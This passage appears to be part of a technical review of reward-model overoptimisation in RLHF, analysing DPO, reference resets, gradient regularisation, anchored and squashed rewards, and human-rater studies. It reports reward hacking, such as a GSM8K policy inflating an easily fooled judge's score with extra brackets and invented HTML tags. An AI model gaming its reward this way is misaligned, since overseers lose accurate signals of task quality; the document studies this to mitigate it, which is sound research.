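Rafailov and colleagues fitted Gao's reinforcement learning curve to the win rates, and its typical error was half that of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in $d$, the form of Gao's best-of-n curve, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning curve. The data therefore support a rise and fall in win rate but don't single out one formula for it.

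The reference policy fails to prevent this because the loss compares it with the trained policy only on answers in the dataset. Rafailov and colleagues give an example with three possible answers. Two annotators disagreed about which of the first two was better, and nobody saw the third. If the reference policy gives the first two answers equal probability, the DPO loss is lowest whenever the trained policy does too. A policy that gives each of them 50% reaches that minimum, but so does one that gives each 0.01% and the third answer 99.98%.

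A KL penalty in reinforcement learning would distinguish these two policies because it is averaged over the trained policy's own answers. If the third answer has a reference probability of 1%, the second policy's KL divergence from the reference policy is about 4.6 nats. At $\beta=0.1$, the penalty reduces the second policy's objective by 0.46, whereas the DPO loss is the same for both policies.

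In this example, the contradictory labels keep the gap in the DPO loss finite, whereas it grows without limit in the earlier case of an undefeated answer. The total probability of the answers in the dataset can still collapse, so a finite target such as IPO's removes only part of the problem. In a toy problem with a single comparison, Rafailov and colleagues found that all three losses moved substantial probability to sequences outside the dataset, at each of three values of $\beta$. Repeated DPO runs moved it to different sequences.

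Training statistics were of little use for detecting overoptimisation. For DPO and SLiC, the loss and the share of pairs that the policy ordered correctly had little relation to the win rate. IPO showed a weak relation, but only because larger models did better on both measures. A fall in the probability of the preferred answers was not a reliable sign of trouble either, because win rates rose early in that fall and dropped only later.

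Rafailov and colleagues also found that length alone explained more of the variation in the policy's log-ratios in the smallest models, and in models of every size when a tighter anchor kept them closer to the reference policy. They hypothesise that a model with limited capacity, or limited freedom to depart from the reference policy, learns the simplest features first. If so, a strong anchor can limit the total change in the policy while increasing the share due to length bias. Penalising length directly did not prevent overoptimisation either.

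### How much optimisation a dataset can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose that the achievable gain in gold reward grows as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\;K)}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL that the developer allows. They derive it from a simple model. The gold rewards of all possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and each prompt makes a random fraction $p$ of the answers relevant. The policy has two limits.

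- A policy within $K$ nats of a reference policy that ignores rewards can gain at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, even with perfect knowledge of the rewards. This is the Donsker-Varadhan bound again, applied to gold reward instead of error.
- $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to a given prompt. The data contain no information about any other answer, so its expected reward is just the average. The developer can at best find the top answer among the $2pM$, and its expected lead over the average is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1+2pM)}$.

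The smaller limit applies. Aouad and colleagues also show that choosing about $\sqrt{2M}$ answers and comparing every pair once comes close to it. For large budgets, this method achieves at least $1/\sqrt2$ of the upper bound, because $\log\sqrt M$ is half of $\log M$. Bradley-Terry noise in the labels does not change the growth rate.

If KL is not the limiting factor, the formula implies steeply diminishing returns to data. The last column shows what would happen if the gain grew with $\log M$ itself:

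| Comparisons | Gain relative to 600, as $\sqrt{\log M}$ | Gain relative to 600, as $\log M$ |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 30,000 | 1.27 | 1.61 |
| 300,000 | 1.40 | 1.97 |
| 150 million | 1.72 | 2.94 |

So 500 times more data buys about 1.4 times the gain, and another factor of 500 adds less than a quarter to that.

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained each proxy on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and measured the highest gold reward that best-of-n reached on 128 new prompts, for any $n$ up to 8,192. They then fitted a straight line to the results as a function of $\sqrt{\log M}$, $\log M$, $\sqrt M$ or $M$. The table gives the share of variance each line explained for the smallest proxy:

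| Labels | $\sqrt{\log M}$ | $\log M$ | $\sqrt M$ | $M$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the higher gold reward | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| Drawn from the Bradley-Terry model | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |

Returns to data clearly diminish, but these results can't distinguish $\sqrt{\log M}$ from $\log M$. With noiseless labels, though, $\sqrt{\log M}$ did fit the two larger proxies better, by a statistically significant margin. The fitted lines also have an intercept, so a good fit doesn't confirm the ratio of 1.4, which comes from the formula alone.

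In the second row, random draws changed 33.6% of the labels. The gain still grew in much the same way, which suggests that proxies can average out a lot of label noise. But Bradley-Terry draws mostly change the labels of pairs with similar scores, where a mistake matters least, so flipping a random third of all labels would be a harsher test.

We learn less about KL from the experiment. Aouad and colleagues recommend letting the KL budget grow in line with $\log(pM)$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons, but nobody knows $p$ for a real dataset. If we use $\log M$ instead, the budget passes 8 nats, the KL of best-of-8,192, at about 3,000 comparisons. Gains should then have stopped growing with $M$, but they kept growing up to 300,000 comparisons. A developer therefore can't use the formula to find a safe KL without first measuring a constant.

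The simple model can't explain a fall in gold reward either. Its proxy is the expected gold reward given the comparisons, so it is right on average about whatever answer the policy chooses. Optimising it harder may stop raising the average gold reward but never lowers it. The decline found in other experiments must come from reward models whose scores differ from this expected value.

Aouad and colleagues also did not train a policy. They tested best-of-n, then approximated the KL-penalised optimum by reweighting the same 8,192 answers from the reference policy. Like the earlier measurements of reward tails, these results are probably weak evidence about errors that only training a policy would expose.

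### Reference resets

A reference reset replaces the fixed reference policy in the KL penalty with the current policy every so often during training. In theory this merely weakens the anchor. If the first round reaches its optimum, the policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(r/\beta)$. The second round starts from there and multiplies by the same factor again:

$$\pi_2\;\propto\;\pi_1\exp(r/\beta)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(2r/\beta)$$

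After $i$ rounds, the policy is the same as it would be after a single round with penalty $\beta/i$. Five rounds at $\beta=0.3$ are equivalent to one round at $\beta=0.06$, so resetting the reference policy should make overoptimisation worse.

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found the opposite. They trained summarisation policies on TL;DR, with an 8-billion-parameter reward model as the gold model. The table shows how often, in per cent, the gold model preferred each policy's summary to the reference summary:

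| Policy | Starting model | DPO | DPO with resets | GRPO, fixed reference | GRPO with resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8 | 45.9 | 45.5 | 62.2 | 78.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6 | 68.0 | 66.6 | 68.5 | 76.4 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 16.4 | 48.5 | 49.7 | 54.1 | 70.2 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28.1 | 71.6 | 73.4 | 82.5 | 82.0 |

For the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, no fixed $\beta$ tested matched the gold reward achieved with resets. Lowering the penalty to $\beta/i$ in round $i$, while keeping the original reference, did better than a constant penalty but worse than resets. Under the exact theory, this schedule and resets lead to the same policy.

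The theory assumes that every round reaches its exact optimum, but real training doesn't, so the path it takes matters. Ackermann and colleagues argue that resets lead training along a path where the proxy is more accurate. In each round, the gradient norm (how steeply the average proxy reward changes with the policy's parameters) jumped, then fell once the reward had levelled off. As it fell, the proxy's Bradley-Terry loss on the policy's current answers also fell, so the proxy agreed better with the gold model. The next round then started from a region where the proxy was reliable, and the new reference kept the policy near it, which a weaker penalty towards the original reference doesn't do.

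This account fits the data, though the evidence for the mechanism is mostly a correlation within training runs. Resets also need many more gradient steps, and longer rounds generally worked better, so some of the advantage may come from longer training. Still, the result is hard to explain if gold reward depends only on KL from the starting policy, because some fixed penalty should then have done as well.

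### Penalising the gradient directly

If low gradients are what matters, a developer can aim for them without any reference policy. Ackermann and colleagues did this by maximising

$$J-\gamma\,\lVert\nabla J\rVert^2$$

where $J$ is the policy's average proxy reward and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. In practice they compute the gradient, take a tiny step along it, compute the gradient again with the same answers, and use the difference between the two to steer towards flatter ground.

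The argument for penalising the gradient is that it favours policies whose reward hardly changes when the parameters change a little. At such a flat maximum, small changes to an answer rarely cause large changes in its score. If the true reward changes only gradually between similar answers, a large jump in the proxy reward between two of them must be an error, so a policy that avoids these jumps also avoids those errors.

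They turn the last step into a bound. Suppose that a share $P$ of the policy's answer pairs are so similar that their gold rewards differ by at most 0.1, while their proxy rewards differ by more than 2. The proxy's Bradley-Terry loss then exceeds the best possible loss by at least

$$2\,\big(\sigma(2)-\sigma(0.1)\big)^2P\approx0.25\,P$$

The proof that flat maxima make such pairs rare assumes continuous actions with normal noise, which is very different from how a language model picks tokens. The practical evidence is stronger. In the gold-model setting, strong gradient regularisation reduced the proxy's loss below its initial value, which neither a KL penalty nor resets did.

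The method should handle pointwise noise well, because it penalises the jumps in score that occur when random errors differ between near-identical answers. It should do less about length bias, because a score that rises steadily with every extra sentence has no sharp peak to avoid. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that the method could favour flat regions where the proxy is wrong.

### Whether the penalty does more than stop training early

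In a second set of experiments, Ackermann and colleagues used GPT-4.1 Nano, a small commercial language model, both to label the comparisons and to judge the results. They stopped every run early, according to its win rate on the training prompts. If a KL penalty only imitated early stopping, it should have added nothing here. Win rates against reference answers, in per cent, were:

| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B |
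|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 12.8 | 20.6 | 26.3 |
| No regularisation | 12.8 | 21.7 | 44.2 |
| KL penalty | 16.9 | 27.6 | 52.8 |
| KL penalty with resets | 17.4 | 27.1 | 49.2 |
| Gradient regularisation | 18.5 | 29.2 | 59.2 |

The penalty added between 4 and 9 points. Part of that may be due to tuning, since the reported scores use the best of several values of $\beta$, but the penalty helped at all three sizes, so tuning probably doesn't explain all of it. The training algorithm may explain why this result differs from Gao's. These runs made a single update per batch of answers, which removes PPO's restraint on moving away from a recent policy. An explicit penalty probably helps more when nothing else limits how far the policy moves.

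Ackermann and colleagues also trained on GSM8K, where each problem has a known answer and nobody has to trust a gold model. One reward came from a rule that checks the final answer and its format. The other replaced the check on the answer with a score from a 1.5-billion-parameter language model, which saw the correct solution but was easy to fool. Without regularisation, the smaller policy learned to raise its score with extra brackets and invented HTML tags. Test accuracy, in per cent, was:

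| Policy and reward | Before training | No regularisation | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B, rule | 3.0 | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
| 1.5B, rule | 37.5 | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |
| 0.5B, judge | 3.0 | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
| 1.5B, judge | 37.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |

When the reward came from the reliable rule, the smaller policy scored 8 points lower with the KL penalty than without it, and the larger one scored almost the same. With the unreliable judge, the policy improved by 18 points if the penalty was applied and lost the ability to do the task if it wasn't. Ackermann and colleagues did not tune the strength of either regulariser for these runs, so the advantage of gradient regularisation over the KL penalty is less certain than the benefit of using some form of regularisation.

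The KL penalty can therefore prevent a collapse that training would otherwise cause, and it can do more than early stopping. But how much it helps depends on how exploitable the reward is, and a developer who sees only the proxy reward can't tell which row of the table applies. Distance from the starting policy is also only a rough guide to where a proxy can be trusted. Resets let the policy move far from its starting point, yet they still produced better summaries in three cases out of four, which suggests that the choice of anchor can matter as much as its strength.

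## Experiments on reference-anchored rewards and losses under noise

Several methods compare an answer, or its score, with a reference, and their developers report that this makes training more robust. But the experiments often change more than one thing at once. Subtracting a reference answer's score centres the reward. Passing the difference through a sigmoid or a threshold reduces the effect of very high scores. If the reference policy is already good, staying close to it helps no matter how bad the scores are. A developer needs to know which of these produced a reported gain, because they may not have a good reference policy.

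### Anchored DPO

Wang's anchored DPO is one of the few methods tested with a separate random error on each answer's score. Let $\tilde R_i$ be the noisy score of answer $i$ among several candidates for one prompt. The method turns the scores into a target distribution $q$ and fits the policy's log-ratios to it:

$$q_i\propto\exp(\tilde R_i/\beta_r),\qquad \tilde p_i\propto\exp\!\left(\frac{1}{\tau}\log\frac{\pi(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid x)}\right),\qquad \mathcal L=-\sum_i q_i\log\tilde p_i$$

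With two candidates, let $u$ be the first answer's log-ratio minus the second's, divided by $\tau$, and let $q$ be the first answer's target probability. The loss is then

$$\mathcal L=\log(1+e^{u})-q\,u$$

With a hard label ($q=1$), this equals $-\log\sigma(u)$, the ordinary DPO loss with $\beta=1/\tau$. The method adds soft labels and lists of more than two answers to DPO, which already used the reference policy.

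If the network is flexible enough, the loss is lowest when $\tilde p=q$. The policy is then proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(\tau\tilde R/\beta_r)$, which is also the solution under a KL penalty with $\beta=\beta_r/\tau$. Errors in the scores therefore enter the exponent in the same way, and the loss has no mechanism for detecting or discounting them.

Wang gives two theoretical reasons to expect robustness. The first is that anchoring cancels offsets such as an annotator's general generosity or a bias towards length. The softmax cancels any offset that all the candidates share, with or without a reference policy, but a length bonus doesn't cancel because it differs between a 100-word answer and a 500-word one. The second reason is an "implicit trust region", meaning that the loss rises steeply as the fitted distribution moves away from a central point. In the paper's own analysis, that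 point is the target $q$, not the reference policy, so when $q$ comes from noisy scores, the loss pulls the policy towards the noise.

### The noise tests

The experiments used small networks with about 8,000 to 260,000 parameters instead of language models. Each prompt was a list of 8 random numbers and each answer another list of 8, and a fixed network supplied the gold rewards. The policy learned to choose among four given answers from 10,000 training examples. Wang corrupted the data in four ways, each at three levels of severity:

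- normal errors on each score, with standard deviations from 1 to 2.5, of which 5% to 20% were outliers with ten times the standard deviation
- Cauchy errors on each score, which have such heavy tails that their mean is undefined
- flipped labels, at rates from 5% to 20%
- test prompts drawn from a different distribution from the training prompts.

Wang measures success by WinMass, the probability given to the truly best answer. Guessing gives 0.25. The largest reported gain, 93%, came under the strongest normal noise, where anchoring raised WinMass from 0.375 to 0.725. Both runs used soft labels.

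The baseline in these comparisons, "standard DPO", has a uniform reference policy, so its reference term is zero, unlike in the DPO of Rafailov and colleagues. Anchored DPO with hard labels is much closer to their method, so the experiment mostly compares DPO with a version without the reference term.

The reference policy also had better data, because Wang trained it for 30 steps on clean scores while the baseline saw only corrupted ones. At the batch size used elsewhere in the experiments, 30 steps cover 960 clean examples. If two answers differ by one point in gold reward, normal errors with a standard deviation of 2.5 on each score reverse their order 39% of the time, even without the outliers. By the bound of Chowdhury and colleagues, one clean comparison is then worth about 20 noisy ones, so the clean examples could carry as much information as 20,000 noisy examples, twice the size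 of the training set. Thirty steps may be too few to extract all of that information, but the advantage could still be large.

The results fit this explanation well. Averaged over the three levels of severity, WinMass with hard labels was:

| Corruption | Uniform reference | Pretrained reference |
|---|---|---|
| Normal errors with outliers | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Cauchy errors | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Flipped labels | 0.64 | 0.73 |
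| Shifted test prompts | 0.71 | 0.75 |

With the pretrained reference policy, the score barely depends on the kind of corruption, as expected if much of the policy's knowledge came from a source unaffected by the noise. The gain is smallest for the shifted prompts, where the training scores contain no added errors and clean pretraining provides little that the baseline lacks.

Wang acknowledges that the pretraining may be unfair and reports that the gain was 8% to 15% in a test with a random reference policy and the middle level of normal noise. In the main results for that noise setting, anchoring with soft labels raised WinMass from 0.493 to 0.746, or 51%, so most of the gain seems to have depended on pretraining. Wang concludes instead that the anchoring structure matters more than the quality of the reference policy, partly because lengthening the pretraining from 30 steps to 100 added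 only another 2% to 3%. But this shows only that most of the benefit of pretraining came from the first 30 steps.

Larger networks benefited more from the anchor. In the same setting, the smallest anchored network reached 0.516 and the largest 0.718, while the baseline stayed between 0.416 and 0.440 at every size. Wang attributes this to the anchor limiting overfitting. But if the reference policy grew along with the trained one, a larger reference policy may also have learned more from the clean examples.

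### What WinMass measures

A large gain in WinMass from anchoring is also puzzling, because Wang computes WinMass from $\tilde p$, which divides out the reference policy's probabilities. At the optimum, $\tilde p=q$ for any reference policy, so with a flexible network and full training the anchor should make no difference to WinMass. Any large gain therefore has to come from incomplete training, from the limits of the network, or from scores that in practice reflect the policy's own probabilities.

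In the last case, a good reference policy would directly improve the trained policy. Suppose the noisy data support odds of 1.5 to 1 in favour of the better of two answers, and the reference policy, trained on clean data, gives it odds of 3 to 1. At $\tau=1$ the trained policy's odds are the product of the two, 4.5 to 1, which is a probability of 82%. The noisy data alone would give 60%.

WinMass also combines ranking accuracy with confidence. A policy that always ranks the best of four answers first but gives it a probability of only 0.375 has a WinMass of 0.375. Noise should lower confidence. With normal errors of standard deviation 2.5, the average soft label for an answer that is truly one point better falls from 0.73 to about 0.60, which still favours the better answer. The baseline's low scores may therefore be partly a sensible response to unreliable data.

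Confidence could also explain why a moving anchor did better than a fixed one. In a separate set of runs, Wang reset the reference after every 5 of the 80 passes over the data. With resets, WinMass rose from 0.702 to 0.780 under normal noise, from 0.709 to 0.759 under Cauchy noise and from 0.740 to 0.785 with flipped labels, but fell slightly with shifted prompts. If every stage reached its optimum, 16 stages would raise odds of 1.5 to 1 to about 660 to 1, putting far more probability on the top answer without changing the order of the answers.

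These experiments also provide little evidence about overoptimisation, because the policy was given only four answers and couldn't search for others that the scores overrate. The loss also turns each score into a label between 0 and 1 before the policy learns from it, which converts extreme errors into something close to label noise. A hard label is equally wrong whether the error was 5 points or 5 million. With the strongest Cauchy errors, for example, two answers one point apart come out in the wrong order 35% of the time.

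### Isolating the anchor

A fair test would give the anchored and unanchored policies the same information. Both would start from the model trained on clean data and train on the same noisy labels with the same loss, differing only in whether the reference term is zero. A second pair of runs would use a reference policy trained only on noisy data, which is closer to a developer's situation. The results should include the reference policy's own score, because an anchored policy that scores 0.72 has learned little if its reference already scores 0.70. Average gold reward at equal KL would be a better measure than WinMass, because a policy couldn't improve it just by becoming more confident.

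Wang's listwise ablation comes closest to isolating the anchor's effect, because it removed the anchor and kept the rest of the loss. Anchoring improved WinMass by 51% under normal noise, 24% under Cauchy noise, 10% with flipped labels and 3.5% with shifted prompts, so soft labels cannot explain these gains. But the fixed reference policy in those experiments was trained on lightly corrupted data, so it may have supplied information that could not be learned from the heavily corrupted training data.

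Comparing soft and hard labels gives a rough idea of how much the labels contribute. With the pretrained reference policy, soft labels did better in 9 of the 12 settings, by an average of 0.015 over all 12. Without it, hard labels did better in 10. (The paper's text says that hard labels won in 7 settings, which matches neither set of results.) These effects are much smaller than the average difference of 0.125 between the pretrained and uniform reference policies with hard labels.

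A reference policy can apparently help even when it contains no knowledge. In two simulated robot tasks, Wang trained a small student network to imitate a larger teacher and anchored the student to its own random starting point. On HalfCheetah, a running task, the anchored student's average return was 279, against $-309$ for ordinary imitation, but both students failed compared with the teacher, which scored 8,477. On Hopper, a hopping task, ordinary imitation reached 37, the fixed anchor reached 177, and an anchor that slowly followed the student reached 856, against the teacher's 1,170. The training signal changed along with the anchor, since the anchored students learned from a value function's rankings of actions and the others learned by matching the teacher's probabilities. Neither task had added noise.

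### Centring on a noisy reference score

Contrastive rewards, proposed in 2024, subtract the average score of the baseline answers from the reward. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a way to penalise uncertainty. Whether it reduces noise depends on how strongly the reward errors are correlated across answers to the same prompt.

Let each score have an error of variance $s^2$, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between the errors of two answers to the same prompt. One can think of each error as a part common to the prompt plus a part of its own. Subtracting the average of $M$ reference scores removes the common part and adds the references' own errors:

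$$\mathrm{Var}(e-\bar e_{\text{ref}})=s^2(1-\rho)\left(1+\frac1M\right)$$

With $s=1$ the error variance is:

| Correlation $\rho$ | No subtraction | 1 reference | 4 references | 16 references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.25 | 1.06 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.11 |

Under pure pointwise noise, where the errors are independent, subtracting one reference score doubles the error variance. Subtracting the average of several reference scores increases the variance by less, but still increases it. Subtraction reduces the variance only when $\rho$, the correlation between errors on responses to the same prompt, exceeds $1/(M+1)$, where $M$ is the number of references. For a single reference, this threshold is one half. The error shared by responses to the same prompt can be large, because Bradley-Terry training leaves each prompt's overall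 level of scores undetermined.

Subtracting the reference score leaves the optimal policy unchanged, as with any baseline, so it can help or harm only how smoothly training proceeds. PPO already subtracts the expected reward predicted by a second network, the critic, which removes the part of a prompt's offset that the critic can predict. The random error in a reference answer's score is harder to predict for a new prompt, and it makes the updates noisier. GRPO subtracts the average reward of a group of answers to the same prompt. The reference score is the same for the whole group, so it cancels out and subtracting it has no effect.

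Fu and colleagues tested centring without squashing by using the average difference between an answer's score and several reference scores as the reward, with no upper limit. This performed significantly worse than their bounded version. The result agrees with the theory, which gives no reason to expect centring alone to stop overoptimisation.

### Squashing the difference

The log-sigmoid transform, also from 2024, caps the reward at zero but sets no lower limit. As Fu and colleagues describe it, the method fits a normal distribution to the scores of the reference answers, takes its 85th percentile as a threshold $c$, and trains on $\log\sigma(r-c)$. The sigmoid reward $\sigma(r-r_{\text{ref}})$, which Fu and colleagues call Preference As Reward, has both an upper and a lower limit.

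The table shows how an error changes the reward of an answer whose correct score is exactly at the reference level or threshold:

| Error in the score | Centred reward | Log-sigmoid | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| $+5$ | $+5.00$ | $+0.69$ | $+0.49$ |
| $+1$ | $+1.00$ | $+0.38$ | $+0.23$ |
| $-1$ | $-1.00$ | $-0.62$ | $-0.23$ |
| $-5$ | $-5.00$ | $-4.31$ | $-0.49$ |

Both transforms limit the reward for overrated answers. The log-sigmoid still punishes an underrated answer almost in full, but this is less dangerous than rewarding an overrated one, because a policy that avoids one good answer can use others. Large negative rewards can still disturb training. Fu and colleagues find that the critic's loss is more stable with a bounded reward, and suggest that extreme rewards make the critic's predictions harder to learn and the policy's updates too aggressive.

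They trained two base models, Gemma2-2B and Llama3-8B, with PPO on two sets of dialogues, UltraFeedback-Binarized and Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data. Three of their seven baselines change the reward model, by averaging the weights of several models (WARM), separating length from quality (ODIN) or penalising large scores during its training. The other four transform its scores, by standardising them, clipping them to within one standard deviation of a running mean, rescaling them to the range seen so far, or applying the log-sigmoid. They measured how often each policy's answers beat those of the starting model, using DeepSeek-V3, a large language model, as the judge.

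Preference As Reward needed only one reference answer per prompt. On AlpacaEval 2.0, its win rate was at least 5 percentage points higher than those of competing methods. It also remained robust through two full passes over the training data, more so than rescaling and weight averaging.

Raising the KL penalty coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the proxy reward and raised the win rate, as did lowering the ceiling on the raw reward. The sigmoid reward ended with about the same proxy reward as the stronger penalty but a consistently higher win rate, so its benefit doesn't seem to come only from keeping the proxy reward down.

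The difference probably arises because the sigmoid flattens as an answer's lead over the reference grows, which makes the KL penalty effectively stronger, whereas a constant penalty on raw scores is equally strict at every lead. Compared with the same KL penalty on raw scores, the sigmoid acts like a penalty about 4 times as strong for the first point of lead and 34 times as strong for the fourth. A finer search over penalty coefficients might still narrow the gap.

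Fu and colleagues also compared the reward model's implied win rate against the reference answers with the judge's. For the methods that transform scores, the two agreed well until the implied win rate passed 0.8, when the judge's win rate suddenly fell. An implied win rate of 0.8 corresponds to a lead of only 1.4 points, where the sigmoid still has 64% of its slope at zero, so the fall begins when the sigmoid has flattened only moderately. The threshold presumably depends on the reward model.

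The evidence therefore supports squashing more than centring. The reference answer still matters because it determines where the curve flattens. With clipping around a running mean, the ceiling rises as training raises the policy's average score, so the policy can keep increasing its score. A sigmoid centred on one fixed number for all prompts would keep the ceiling in place without using reference answers. Comparing it with $\sigma(r-r_{\text{ref}})$ under otherwise equal conditions would show how much each prompt's own reference adds.

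These runs provide evidence about overoptimisation with an ordinary reward model, not about added noise, and Fu and colleagues filtered noise out of the data beforehand. They also chose training settings under which the proxy reward kept growing. Those settings suit a study of reward hacking, but they may make the unprotected baselines look worse than they would with careful tuning.

The finding that one reference is enough is only partly reassuring under pointwise noise, because adding references does not remove the bias that the noise causes. Suppose an answer is truly one point better than each reference answer, and all scores carry independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. The average reward is then 0.68 instead of the correct 0.73. Preference As Reward applies the sigmoid to each difference before averaging, so extra references make the reward less variable but leave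 its average at 0.68. Averaging the reference scores first and then applying a single sigmoid would raise the average reward towards 0.70 as references are added. The bias is small either way, which may be why the number of references made so little difference.

### Threshold rewards

The most extreme form of squashing gives every answer one of two rewards. Wang and colleagues arrive at such a rule from a different concern, that a KL penalty preserves the reference policy's faults. In their example, the reference policy answers a political question with a left-leaning reply 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. The user values the left-leaning reply at 1 and the neutral one at 2. With $\beta=1$ and these values as rewards, the optimised policy gives the neutral reply only 23% of the time. With rewards of 0 and 3 instead, it does so 69% of the time, and the user's average value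 rises from 1.23 to 1.69.

With only two answers, exaggerating the reward gap from 1 to 3 has the same effect as lowering $\beta$ to a third of its value, so the example shows only that the penalty was too strong for this user. The KL divergence rises from 0.07 to 1.0 nats.

The general problem is more interesting. Wang and colleagues treat it as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a move and the other then responds as well as possible. The reward designer chooses any reward between 0 and $B$, and the response is the optimal KL-penalised policy for that reward. If the user's value for an answer is $v(y)$, raising that answer's reward slightly changes the average value by

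$$\frac{\pi(y)}{\beta}\big(v(y)-\mathbb E_\pi[v]\big)$$

The change is positive for answers better than the policy's average and negative for the rest. The best reward is therefore $B$ for every answer above a threshold and 0 for every answer below it, where the threshold is the average value under the resulting policy. One can find the threshold numerically by sampling answers from the starting model and scoring them. The threshold differs from prompt to prompt, so this rule also uses a reference level, but that level comes from the optimised policy rather than the starting one.

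They applied the method to inference-time alignment, which steers a model as it generates text without changing its weights. Average reward improved, and GPT-4 rated the answers as better than or tied with each baseline's in more than 66% of comparisons on average. That figure is hard to interpret because it counts ties as successes. Two equally good methods that tied 32% of the time would each score 66%.

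The derivation assumes that the learned reward is the user's true value. To see what independent errors do, take normally distributed gold rewards with variance 1, normal errors with standard deviation $s$, and $B/\beta=3$. The threshold policy then has a KL of 1.0 nats, and the table compares its gold gain with that of an ordinary KL-penalised policy at the same KL:

| Error standard deviation $s$ | Threshold reward | Raw reward |
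|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.16 | 1.42 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.63 |

Noise reduces the gains from the raw and thresholded rewards by the same proportion, so the threshold gives no extra protection against this kind of error. The raw reward does better throughout these tests because the threshold rule is optimal when the reward range is limited, not when KL is limited. The threshold does better when errors are rare but very large, because it prevents any answer's odds against another from growing by more than a factor of $e^3$, or about 20.

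Even there, the method of estimating the threshold matters. Suppose 15 of 16 sampled answers have ordinary scores averaging 0, and the other has a false score of 100. The threshold is a weighted average of the scores, so the false score raises it to about 57. All 15 ordinary answers then get a reward of 0, however good they are, and only the overrated answer gets $B$. The cap still limits how often the policy gives that answer, but training on this prompt no longer favours good answers over bad ones. Wang and colleagues also propose a relaxed version of their rule for greater robustness. A threshold set by rank, such as the top tenth of the sampled scores in Sriraman and Block's rule, would avoid this failure, because a highest score of 100 moves it no more than a highest score of 3.

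## Evidence from human raters and deployed models

Nearly all the experiments so far used a model as the judge. Two early projects, one at OpenAI in 2020 and one at Anthropic in 2022, instead collected human ratings at several stages of optimisation. Evidence about more recent commercial models comes mostly from their developers' statements.

### Human ratings of optimised summaries

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained models to summarise Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens. They paid contractors to compare pairs of summaries and gave them detailed instructions and regular feedback. The contractors agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another (73%).

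*Learning to summarize from human feedback* tested how far policies could be optimised against a reward model with 1.3 billion parameters, fitted to about 47,000 human comparisons of summaries. The researchers trained a range of PPO policies with different KL penalties, and contractors compared each policy's summaries with human-written ones. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, people's preference for them fell behind the reward model's predictions, which eventually became anti-correlated with people's actual choices.

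This is overoptimisation in the strict sense, measured by human judges. The falling curves that Gao and colleagues later measured were therefore not just a product of using a model as the judge. Independent, light-tailed noise should not have caused such a fall, so the reward model's errors were probably either related to quality or heavy-tailed.

The strength of the penalty greatly affected how far the policies moved. Three policies trained against this reward model with coefficients of 0.10, 0.07 and 0.05 ended 3.8, 9.4 and 19 nats from the starting model, so halving the coefficient increased the KL fivefold. The most heavily optimised policy was at about 250 nats. The project's two final policies used a coefficient of 0.05 and a newer reward model, and ended at 18 nats (1.3 billion parameters) and 14 nats (6.7 billion). People preferred the smaller policy's summaries to the human-written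 ones 61% of the time.

A strong enough penalty therefore kept the policies in a range where people still liked the results. The experiment doesn't show whether stopping an unpenalised run early would have worked as well.

Stiennon and colleagues also measured how often the larger reward model agreed with a contractor about two summaries from the same policy. Agreement, in per cent, was:

| Source of both summaries | Two contractors | Reward model and contractor |
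|---|---|---|
| 1.3B model, supervised training only | 68.6 | 70.8 |
| 6.7B model, supervised training only | 70.8 | 69.7 |
| 6.7B model, optimised on the reward | 60.4 | 62.3 |

The reward model's accuracy fell by more than 7 points on the optimised policy's summaries. Agreement between contractors fell by about as much, although this second figure has a standard error of 6 points. The reward model's accuracy therefore probably fell because the optimised summaries were harder to tell apart, not because they were unlike its training data. At 14 nats, it still predicted a contractor's choice about as well as another contractor did.

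The reward models also made consistent errors. When people improved a summary by making it longer, the larger reward model and a second group of people each preferred the new version 89% of the time. When the improvement made the summary shorter, people still preferred it 76% of the time, but the reward model only 66%. On posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, where nobody is asking for advice, the smaller reward model usually preferred the reference summary with "What should I do?" added at the end. The larger one usually rejected the addition, but was less reliable at rejecting a post's title repeated twice.

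The human ratings also support Gao and colleagues' warning against using KL divergence to compare optimisation methods. At the same average proxy reward, people rated best-of-n and PPO summaries about equally, although the PPO policies had a much larger KL divergence from the starting model.

### Separate preference models for training and testing

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained models of up to 52 billion parameters for open-ended conversation. Crowdworkers chatted with a model and picked the better of two replies at each turn. The crowdworkers agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time, so their labels were noisier than those of OpenAI's contractors.

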